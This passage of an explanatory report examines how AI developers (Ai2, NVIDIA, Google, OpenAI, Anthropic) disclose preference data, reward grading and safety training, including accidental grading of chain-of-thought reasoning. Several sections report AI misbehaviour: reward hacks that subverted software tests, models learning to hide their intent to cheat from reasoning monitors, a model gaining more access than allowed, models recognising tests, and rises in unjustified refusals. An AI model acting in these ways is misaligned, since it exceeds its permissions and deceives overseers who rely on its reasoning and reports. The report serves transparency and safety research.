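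### HelpSteer3: preferences from 6,400 people

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is a public preference dataset in which people made the choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited them. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency in the language for tasks in the 13 languages other than English.

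Each annotator saw a conversation and two responses written by different models. They chose one of six ratings, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or indicated that neither response was valid, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models. Three to five annotators judged each pair.

NVIDIA removed much of the disagreement between raters before calculating how well they agreed. The resulting weighted kappa was very high, at 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Suppose five people rate a pair −3, −1, +2, +2 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first response. NVIDIA keeps the three ratings closest to each other, which are +2, +2 and +3, and records a preference of +2. The two people who preferred the first response are left out. NVIDIA also dropped pairs on which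 even the three closest ratings were more than 2 points apart. The kappa therefore measures how consistent the cleaned data are, and is only weak evidence of how often people agree on which response is better.

The annotators' instructions also shaped their choices. NVIDIA told those judging code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their choices picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a test where guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest the emphasis on style explains the low score. Such data could still help developers whose users have to read and maintain the code, but they are a poor substitute for software tests.

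HelpSteer3 also shows that a developer can publish comparisons bought from a commercial supplier, along with the guidelines. Ai2 used models instead, which made its preference data easier to release but meant that the data contained no human choices.

### What the released data and checkpoints make possible

Because Ai2 had released its checkpoint and prompts, Geng and colleagues could start the Tülu experiment from the same checkpoint, keep the prompts, and change only the preference pairs. With only a paper, they would have had to rebuild the earlier stages first. They were not fully independent of Ai2, but any other group could have run the same ablation (an experiment that changes or removes one part of a recipe to measure its effect).

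Outside researchers have used data and checkpoints from earlier fully open models to study how models change during training, how they acquire concepts, and how much they memorise. Such research requires a model's training text, or copies of the model from different points in training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the previous generation, cites studies of this kind. Researchers have also used Olmo models for comparison in experiments on what Qwen2.5 learns from faulty rewards.

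Researchers can also check open training data for contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the data. Ai2 searched its post-training data for eight-token sequences that also appear in test questions, and removed examples that shared at least half of a question's sequences. Like DeepSeek's filter for R1, this filter can miss paraphrased questions, but others can repeat the search with stricter settings.

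Ai2 ran a second check by training Olmo 3's base model with random rewards, so that right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn a point. If the model had memorised test answers, even this training might have led it to reproduce them, but its scores stayed flat or fell. This suggests that the tests used in the experiment had not leaked into the training data, though it cannot rule out every leak.

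Users can also link parts of a response to matching passages in the training data with OlmoTrace, a tool described in Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025). A match shows what the model could have learned from, but only an experiment, such as retraining without that passage, could show that the passage affected the response. Ai2 therefore goes too far in saying that this reveals "not only what the model is doing, but why".

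Ai2 estimates that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think cost about $2.75 million, mostly for pre-training, assuming $2 per GPU hour. At the same price, the extra 21 days of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 would add about $226,000. A single preference training run took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, which would cost about $2,300. A university group could therefore afford to test other preference pairs on the released checkpoint, but probably not to repeat the long reinforcement learning run.

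### Where the openness ends

In the table of scores, Olmo 3.1 Think is well behind Qwen3 32B on science questions and programming. Ettinger and colleagues compare it only with open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so it is even further behind frontier models. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 78.1%, close to the 75% that DeepSeek reported for R1, which is 20 times the size but almost a year older. Findings from Olmo may not hold for much larger models trained with far more reinforcement learning.

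Ai2 has since released Olmo Hybrid, which its *Newsletter archive* dates to March 2026 and describes as twice as data-efficient. In October 2026, Ai2 released code for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Its announcements from August to November 2026 do not include an Olmo 4.

The other limit is Olmo's dependence on less open models. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated most of the reasoning it was trained to imitate, Qwen3 generated both responses in its preference pairs and evaluated its chat responses, and GPT-4.1 generated software tests. Outsiders can read all 2.25 million fine-tuning examples, but they cannot find out what training led QwQ or R1 to reason that way. Some traits of such models carry over to models trained on their output. Ai2 filtered out responses that named other developers, contained too many Chinese characters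 or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning, but these filters could catch only the traits Ai2 had thought to look for.

Ai2 also offers Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a version with fewer such influences. Ai2 trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning or preference training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. But the last part of the base model's training included reasoning written by other models. Those texts are public, so researchers can remove them and retrain the base model. They would then have to repeat every later stage on the new base model to see how much the other models influenced Olmo.

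## Gemini 3: post-training described in two sentences

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month as Olmo 3. People can use the model only through Google's products and API. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) provides the main public account of its post-training, in two sentences. In the first, Google says the post-training data included instruction-tuning data (examples for supervised fine-tuning), reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data". In the second, it says the model's reinforcement learning techniques "can leverage multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". The card's later list of safety measures includes "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback".

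### What Google's wording covers

An outsider can infer from the phrase "human-preference data" that judgments about better and worse responses influenced the model. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, Google asks cloud customers who tune Gemini models on their own feedback to provide pairs of responses, with one marked as preferred. Google does not say whether its own preference data have the same format or how many judgments it used.

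Google also does not say whose preferences it used. The card lists sources for the training data as a whole, including users of Google's products, Google's workforce, commercial licences and AI-generated data. Any of these could have supplied preferences, but Google does not link any of them to the preference data. The word "human" suggests that people made the choices, but DeepSeek also described capturing human preferences when its V3 model had compared all of R1's pairs.

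Whoever made the judgments may have seen only the final answers, or the reasoning as well. Raters who see the chain of thought may favour reasoning that is friendly and easy to follow. Training on their choices would then make the model write more reasoning of this kind, whether or not it reasoned any better. To avoid interfering with R1's reasoning, DeepSeek left it out of the helpfulness reward.

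The sentence on reinforcement learning describes what Google's techniques can do. Google most likely did use all three kinds of data, since the sentence appears under the heading "Training Dataset" and would otherwise have little point. But the sentence would be true whether theorem-proving problems made up a third of the training or one problem in a thousand.

"Theorem-proving data" could mean formal proofs, which Lean can check, or proofs in ordinary prose, which need a grader like the one DeepSeek trained for DeepSeekMath-V2. "Multi-step reasoning" data might be problems with known answers, worked solutions, or solutions graded line by line. Google does not say whether it rewarded sound steps or only correct results.

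"Critic" traditionally means a value model like the one in PPO, but Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 uses it for a language model that grades responses against a written rubric. Google combines these grades with the scores of a reward model fitted to human preferences. The Gemini 3 Pro card repeats the term without defining it, so the method is probably similar. If so, part of Gemini's feedback resembles Kimi K2's, although Moonshot published some of K2's rubrics and Google's card contains none. Google mentions critics only among its safety measures, so it is unclear whether they also graded responses to ordinary requests.

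DeepSeek's figures for R1 show how much more specific a developer can be:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 3 Pro card |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | 804,745 | not stated |
| Reinforcement learning prompts with checkable answers | 88,000 | not stated |
| Preference pairs for helpfulness | 66,000 | not stated |
| Who compared the responses | DeepSeek-V3 | "human", with no details |
| Use of the preference reward | last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage | not stated |

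The last row matters most for how a model behaves. Google's two sentences would be true whether a developer used a preference reward from the first step to the last or only for a few hundred steps at the end. The opposite trends in R1's and Olmo's AlpacaEval scores suggest that the resulting models might be quite different.

### The fuller account of Gemini 2.5

Google had published more about the previous generation. In June 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) described the post-training data as "vetted" instruction-tuning data and "human preference and tool-use data". Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no points on data acquisition for this wording. By November, Google had removed "vetted" and "tool-use" from the description and added reinforcement learning data. Google probably had not stopped training its models to use tools, because it recommends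 Gemini 3 Pro for agentic work. If a kind of data is missing from the list, that is therefore weak evidence that Google did not use it.

The sentence on reinforcement learning is probably based on one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025. Google added that earlier sentence, about novel reinforcement learning techniques, to its older description of the data.

In the 2.5 Flash card, Google also refers readers to the technical report for more detail. In *Gemini 2.5*, notes on the report, newfacade quotes its passage on post-training. Google names three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. It says it improved the quality of the data in each, partly by using the model itself for quality control, and used more computing power for reinforcement learning than before. It also put more weight on verifiable and model-generated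 rewards.

The Gemini 2.5 report makes clear whether Google trained a reward model for Gemini 2.5. Readers can't tell this from the cards' phrase "human preference data" alone, since DPO uses the same data without a reward model. The report also shows that models helped control the quality of the training data, so Google's models may have influenced which human judgments Google kept. But the passage doesn't give the number of examples or comparisons, and the Gemini 3 Pro card links to separate pages on Google's benchmark methods and on severe risks, not to a technical report on Gemini 3.

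### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The technical report came out only after a public dispute. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which Fortune (2025) described as an apparent violation of promises to the US government and international bodies. Google had agreed to publish reports covering its safety evaluations, significant performance limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023 it had also committed to a voluntary G7 code under which developers should report publicly on what their systems can do and where people should not use them.

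The first version of the card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), was six pages long and is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety evaluations "meager", Fortune reported. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and that a more detailed technical report would follow with the final version of the model family. That report was available by 26 June, when Google updated the 2.5 Flash card.

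In August 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament took up the complaint in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other developers had made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

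Google eventually published both documents, so the dispute is largely about whether a preview counts as a release. That distinction would have been little help to someone deciding in early April whether to rely on the model, because it was available without its safety results. The criticism of the delay therefore seems fair. But the promises Fortune quotes concern tests, limitations and risks, so Google could have kept them all on launch day without revealing who compared the responses in its preference data.

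Google has since published its model cards more promptly. It published the Gemini 3 Pro card in the same month it released the model. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October 2026, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, gives the same date for the model's card.

### Cards that refer to earlier cards

For several models released in 2026, Google refers readers to another model's card for a description of the training data. The training data entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, says that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and directs readers to that model's card. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), written for the European Union in July, repeats the Gemini 3 Pro card's sentence on post-training data.

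Readers have to follow a longer chain of references for the smaller Flash models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May.

References like these avoid repetition when nothing has changed, but Gemini 3.7 Flash performs much better than its predecessor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. The score rose from 48.6% to 65.3% on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, and from 5.4% to 14.9% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests agents. Google attributes the new version to "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". That could mean a better reinforcement learning algorithm on the same problems, or the same algorithm with a new reward. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Google collected any new preferences between July and August.

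With Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind published a much longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose contents list extends to page 92. "Model Training" begins on page 8, in the chapter on safety measures, and the next section begins on page 9. The chapter on severe risks starts on page 13 and takes up most of the rest, with sections on independent external testing, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and possible loss of control. Page counts don't measure quality, but Google has clearly expanded its reporting on risk tests far more than its reporting on training.

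### What Google's tests can establish

Google writes that the Gemini 3 Pro card includes more essential information than earlier cards did. This is true for the sources of training data. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists user data, licensed data and synthetic data, none of which the 2.5 Flash card mentions.

Google also reports that, in automated safety tests, violations of its content policies in text fell by 10.4 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and the tone of refusals improved by 7.9 points. Violations in responses to images rose by 3.1 points. Unjustified refusals of borderline but acceptable requests rose by 3.7 points, if the figure follows the convention that Google states in its later cards. Google's staff reviewed the cases flagged as worse by hand and judged nearly all of them to be false alarms or not egregious.

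These figures show the direction of change but not the absolute rates. A fall of 10.4 points could take the share of violating responses from 12% to 1.6%, or from 50% to 39.6%. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents, noted that absolute numbers were also missing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers cannot add up the changes from card to card either, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that results in different cards are not directly comparable.

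The tests also cannot show which part of the training caused an improvement. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that an outside reader should be able to trace a safety claim from the measured behaviour to the steps meant to improve it, and then to the remaining risk. Google's Gemini 3 Pro card reports a better tone and lists human and critic feedback among its safety measures, but gives no result for a model trained without that feedback.

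Google's researchers can investigate this because they have access to the training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* examines how often models choose wrongly in ethical dilemmas, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. It concludes that supervised fine-tuning is "a high leverage place to intervene" in Gemini's safety and behaviour. A reader of the model card could easily have credited these traits to human preferences. The finding suggests that the instruction-tuning data deserve at least as much attention from outsiders as the preferences, which Google mentions in the same sentence.

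Training details would also help readers judge the scores. If a critic used in training had instructions similar to those of the automated test for tone, part of the 7.9-point gain could come from learning what that kind of grader scores highly, as may have happened with R1 on Arena-Hard. Google has some protection against this because specialists outside the model development team try to provoke bad behaviour by hand. They found safety similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google also said it kept the prompts for some tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash from the model team, but the Gemini 3 Pro card does not include that assurance.

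Tests of dangerous abilities depend less on knowing how the model was trained, because a model that can break into a computer system is dangerous whether it learned this from textbooks or from reinforcement learning. Google compares its models with "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests but none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. It met the alert threshold for cybersecurity but reached no critical level in any domain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives further details.

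A model that fails to break in may still be able to do more than it showed, so Google also tests whether its models can recognise their situation and act without being noticed. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth. By August 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognise a testing environment but could not get around its restrictions. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, and training against human or model graders could reinforce that difference. To check for this, outside researchers would want to know what the graders rewarded and whether the model could detect when it was being graded.

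## OpenAI and Anthropic: long safety reports, short accounts of training

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some of what their graders could see during training, mostly by reporting their own mistakes. Their system cards are long but describe data and training in a page or less. More specific facts are scattered across research papers, risk reports and a summary that OpenAI prepared for the European Union.

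### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 in a post called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. The company wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, for example by noticing mistakes, breaking hard steps into simpler ones and trying a different approach when one failed. Charts showed o1's accuracy on the AIME rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem, but the axes for computing power had no numbers.

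OpenAI did not describe the training problems, the reward or the amount of human feedback. Its one clue about its methods was a "learned scoring function" that chose among o1's attempts at a problem. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with a single attempt at each, and 93% when the function chose among 1,000 attempts. The process reward model trained on PRM800K had also been used to choose among attempts, but OpenAI did not say whether the new function graded steps or whole solutions. OpenAI reported human preferences only from a test in which people compared answers from o1-preview, an early version, with answers from GPT-4o. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and math, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

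The post included several full chains of thought as examples, but users of o1 saw only a summary written by a model. OpenAI said that in deciding this it had weighed the user's experience, its competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It developed the argument about monitoring most fully. A developer might catch a model planning to manipulate a user, but only if the model writes down what it is considering. Training the chain of thought to follow policies or please users could teach the model to leave such plans out. Without that training, the chain of thought may contain text that OpenAI would not want to show its customers, so OpenAI hid it.

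OpenAI has since described the chain of thought as "a private space" in which the model learns that it can think without punishment. The approach has had some success. OpenAI's monitor, which read a coding agent's reasoning along with its actions, was very good at spotting attempts to subvert software tests. During training, that agent found two reward hacks that affected nearly all its environments.

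This is a good argument against training the chain of thought, but a weaker one for hiding it. DeepSeek showed users R1's reasoning, though only after training the model to write it in a friendlier style, the kind of shaping OpenAI wanted to avoid. OpenAI could have shown the unpolished text with a warning, but that would have risked some embarrassment and, more importantly, given competitors text to train on.

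### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI published a much fuller account of one part of its training. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues describe how the company teaches reasoning models to follow written safety rules:

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It writes rules for categories such as self-harm and illicit behaviour, and sorts a set of prompts into the same categories.
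2. The model answers each prompt with the relevant rules in front of it, and its chain of thought discusses how they apply.
3. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, including the reasoning. The model now has to recall the rules from memory.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and the judge scores the answers against the rules. OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the judge at this stage, to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

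In one of the paper's examples, a user disguises a question with a simple cipher. The model decodes it, finds that the user wants help evading the police, recalls the rule on illicit behaviour and declines.

People contribute the rules, much as Moonshot's staff wrote rubrics for K2, but no person writes the reasoning or chooses between responses. When a policy changes, OpenAI can have models produce new examples instead of paying for another round of annotation. The paper reports that the method made models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. But it covers only safety and does not explain how OpenAI made the starting model helpful, which is where ordinary human preferences probably matter most.

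The method is also in tension with OpenAI's reason for hiding o1's reasoning. OpenAI had written that it could not train policy compliance into the chain of thought, yet step 4 trains the model to imitate reasoning about policy. Treating the two differently is defensible, because imitation shows the model what to consider, while a reward for respectable-looking reasoning would give it an incentive to conceal its other reasoning. Still, when a model trained this way cites a rule before refusing, the citation is weak evidence of why it refused, because the model was trained to cite rules.

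### OpenAI's cards in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) contains about 110 words on data and training. OpenAI writes that it trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered to reduce personal information, and that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to "refine their thinking process". The passage does not mention human feedback, reward models or graders. In the contents list, it is on page 6, and the chapter on severe risks starts on page 71.

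The training passage for Astra names no data sources, though OpenAI's earlier system cards were slightly more specific. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists data that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The card for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, still names the public internet as a source.

People still contributed to the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union and dated one day before the card, says that OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, subject to users' privacy settings. OpenAI and its vendors also created data for many kinds of tasks, and experienced professionals helped produce examples of real office work. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data. Other models, some from outside OpenAI, may have written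 examples for following instructions, reasoning, coding and safety.

The seven-page summary gives far more detail about where the data came from than the card does, but it does not mention preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. The professionals might have written documents for Astra to imitate, set tasks with rubrics, or chosen between drafts that Astra wrote. Their judgment would influence Astra differently in each case.

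According to other chapters of the card, OpenAI teaches the model its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, through "a large and varied set of examples" of the principles in use. Training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they occur, and an automated attacker called GPT-Red generates malicious instructions for the model to practise resisting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that improvements in alignment extended to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not say who or what did the grading.

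Users' judgments do appear in one test, in which OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations where users flagged a factual error and checks whether the new model repeats it. So OpenAI keeps such feedback and finds it useful for measurement. The test doesn't show whether the feedback also entered Astra's reward, which matters because people can flag only the errors they notice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, has one entry for data and training in its contents list and more than a dozen for severe risks and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) comments on the card chapter by chapter, omitting what is neither new nor important. Its headings skip from the overview to OpenAI's internal use of the models, which weakly suggests that the card's training section contained little new information.

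### Anthropic's cards and Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) is more than 190 pages long. The section "Training data and process" takes up part of page 10, and much of it is about the company's web crawler. Anthropic describes post-training in a single 27-word sentence, writing that Opus 5 "underwent rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make its behaviour match the values in Claude's constitution. By comparison, the chapter on the model's welfare runs from page 119 to page 147.

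In a separate two-sentence passage, "Crowd workers", Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The rest of the passage is about fair pay and safe working conditions. "Preference selection" is clearer than Google's "human-preference data", because it establishes that people choose between responses. But the description covers Anthropic's models in general, and does not include the number of workers or comparisons, or how much of the preference data for Opus 5 came from people.

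Outsiders can learn more from the constitution about what Anthropic wants than about how people's choices shape the model. Anthropic introduced the idea in 2022, when it had a model compare pairs of responses against written principles and used the model's choices to train for harmlessness. It still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness. When Anthropic published the current constitution in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Some of Claude's preference data therefore consist of a model's judgments based on rules that people wrote, as in R1 and K2.

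Anthropic also uses the constitution to evaluate its models, and Opus 5 scored particularly high for adherence to it in an automated audit. Because the same text guides both the training and the test, the score is open to the same doubt as R1's on Arena-Hard. Anthropic's main protection is to keep its audits out of training. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how. When an audit finds a problem, researchers build a simple test that reproduces it and try remedies on that test. They draw the training data for the remedy from a source separate from both the audit and the simple test, so the audit remains a fair check.

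*Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, shows why this separation matters. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the models could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test raised the score but did not improve the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero on the test, where the model faced the dilemmas itself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

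The experiments are good evidence that narrow practice can produce a high test score. They are weaker evidence about how current models acquired their values, because the experiments used older models and the Opus 5 training passage gives no amounts for these kinds of data.

The risk update describes training in the sort of detail that the card's training passage lacks. After Mythos Preview took worrying actions in early internal use, such as gaining more access than it should have, Anthropic added reinforcement learning tasks that tempted the model to take such actions and penalised it if it did. Some tasks began with the misbehaviour already under way, so that the model would learn to admit it and avoid making things worse. Anthropic gave no reward for completing these tasks, because a reward could have taught the model to misbehave less visibly.

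### When graders could read the reasoning

The most surprising disclosures are about the chain of thought. The code that computes the reward receives a record of the model's attempt, so the reasoning can affect the score unless the developer first removes it from the record.

Suppose a model writes the same spreadsheet formula twice. In one chain of thought it tests the formula, and in the other it writes "I haven't tested this, but it looks right." A grader that sees only the answers has no reason to score them differently, but one that also sees the reasoning might give 0.8 to the tested formula and 0.6 to the untested one. The average is 0.7, so the update makes the attempt with the test more likely and the attempt with the admission less likely. The model might learn to test its formulas, or just to stop admitting when it hasn't.

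In the risk update, Anthropic reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, so models fitted to judgments about good responses may also have scored private reasoning. The reasoning probably changed the reward in fewer than 8% of episodes, because a program that only matches a final answer would not have used the reasoning. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

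*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists two earlier cases. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) One was a separate error in training Claude Opus 4.6. In the other, graders could see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

OpenAI found a similar problem after it built a system to scan past training runs. Redwood Research responded to a draft of OpenAI's account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The table shows the cases for which the companies or Redwood gave a share.

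| Model | Share of training with visible reasoning | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% of samples | mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% of episodes | the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts | the graders were language models |

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to its reward code. If 8% of all inputs contained reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 did would be about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have found the smaller error at most 1% of the time. A more sensitive method is to alter only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes.

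Outsiders could have done neither, because both methods require the reward code. They also could not have inferred the errors from the finished models. Users usually see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Even the full text would not show why a thought was missing, since it may never have occurred or training may have discouraged the model from writing it. Researchers would need the training records, or a second copy of the model trained without the error, to tell which. Anthropic had the records but missed the error in two models before reporting it for a third.

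OpenAI tried to measure the damage by comparing graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no clear difference in their scores. A measure of how much the chain of thought reveals also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, and again found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

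Redwood Research found this evidence largely reassuring. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Some doubt remains because of the size of the training run. OpenAI's comparison could have missed an effect on 1% of the scores. OpenAI considers the size of the run commercially sensitive, but the reviewer guessed that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of the problem. The reviewer put the chance that the model had learned to leave out worrying goals at perhaps 3%.

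Given these disclosures, a chain of thought with no sign of misconduct is weaker evidence that the model behaved well. In OpenAI's own experiments, models penalised for revealing an intention to cheat sometimes learned to hide it and kept cheating. A stated intention to cheat is still strong evidence, since the disclosed rewards were more likely to suppress such statements than to encourage them.

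The doubt is smaller for long, difficult problems, where a model usually needs to write down its intermediate steps. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so its results did not depend on a code hidden in the wording. But a model can skip a check without writing anything about it.

Accidents may not be the main influence. One Redwood writer suspects that Claude's reasoning leaves out more than OpenAI's models' reasoning does largely because Claude does not distinguish strongly between its private reasoning and its output. Graders score the output, and what the model learns from those scores can carry over to its reasoning. Models can also inherit habits from earlier models. Early in training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had imitated still earlier ones, and the oldest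 had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training involved "no significant direct CoT grading pressures". Because of the word "direct", this statement does not rule out either of these routes. GPT-5.4 was one of the models that generated synthetic data for Astra, but OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.4 Thinking was involved or whether the data included its reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and is still investigating why.

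### Which details need to stay secret

Developers have real reasons to withhold parts of their training, but each reason covers only certain details.

| Detail | Main reason to withhold it | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Full chains of thought | copying by distillation | samples, with fuller access for outside testers |
| Training problems, reward code and mix of data | competition | the kinds of problem and grader |
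| Total amount of reinforcement learning | competition | a range, or a comparison with a published experiment |
| Attack prompts used in safety training | misuse | the written policy and the test design |
| Design of monitors | security | whether training used them as a reward |
| Who compared responses, and how many comparisons people made | competition, but only weakly | the groups of people and rough shares |
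| Whether graders saw the reasoning | hardly any | the affected share and the tasks |

Competition is the broadest reason the companies say little about training. In its risk update, Anthropic redacts material that would reveal proprietary information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Some redactions are meant to prevent misuse, but every redaction note in the section on training monitoring cites intellectual property. A competitor could save months of work if it had Anthropic's training tasks or the code that scores them. It would gain much less from learning, for example, that nurses compared a tenth of the medical answers and a model compared the rest.

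Developers can disclose useful information about a number without revealing it. OpenAI kept the size of its reinforcement learning run private, but disclosed that all but one of its experiments on graded reasoning had more affected samples than any of the released models, which let outsiders judge whether the experiments were large enough to be relevant. Similarly, the public summary for Astra gives the amount of training text as a broad range, more than 10 trillion tokens. A developer could also report the number of preference comparisons as a range.

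The risk of distillation is a stronger argument for withholding details, but it applies to fewer of them. DeepSeek's small models showed that a competitor can gain a great deal from a large collection of a stronger model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, also presents such copying as a risk to safety and national security, and singles out exact reasoning traces as important to protect for cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI strengthened its defences against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2.

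None of this applies to a description of how graders work, because nobody can use a paragraph about who compared a model's answers to train another model to reason. OpenAI also sometimes publishes part of the reasoning. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, links to two new results about gaps between prime numbers, with proofs and an "abridged chain of thought". Mathematicians can check the proofs without the omitted text, but a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model considered deceiving its user may need it.

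Developers can reasonably withhold the prompts used in safety training to prevent misuse, since a collection of successful attacks would help people find new ones. Misuse is a poor reason to withhold the policy that graders apply, and both companies already publish general versions of theirs. OpenAI also explains, without publishing the prompts, how it tests resistance to attacks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data, so readers can tell that the scores reflect more than memorised defences.

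Security is a reason to withhold details about access to the weights and how monitors work. A published description of a monitor could help an intruder, and a later model might read about it in its training data. But disclosing that reward code had access to 8% of the reasoning doesn't help anyone break into Anthropic's systems. It mainly exposes the company to criticism that a developer would have avoided by never looking for the error. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for reporting their errors, and OpenAI also deserves credit for its account of the GPT-4o update.

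A developer can give outside reviewers access to details that should not be public. Anthropic promised some reviewers the text it had redacted and asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Redwood's questions led OpenAI to add important information to its post. OpenAI also let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, see Astra's chain of thought on two of Apollo's three days of testing. But Apollo could not see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison for how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested.

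## Users' ratings as a training signal: GPT-4o and Chatbot Arena

OpenAI's account of a failed April 2025 update to GPT-4o is one of the most detailed explanations a developer has given of a preference signal going wrong. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, but this section covers it because of that account. The signal came from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A dispute about how developers were using Chatbot Arena votes began the same month. In both cases, outsiders learned only afterwards how users' judgments had influenced the models or their scores.

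### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

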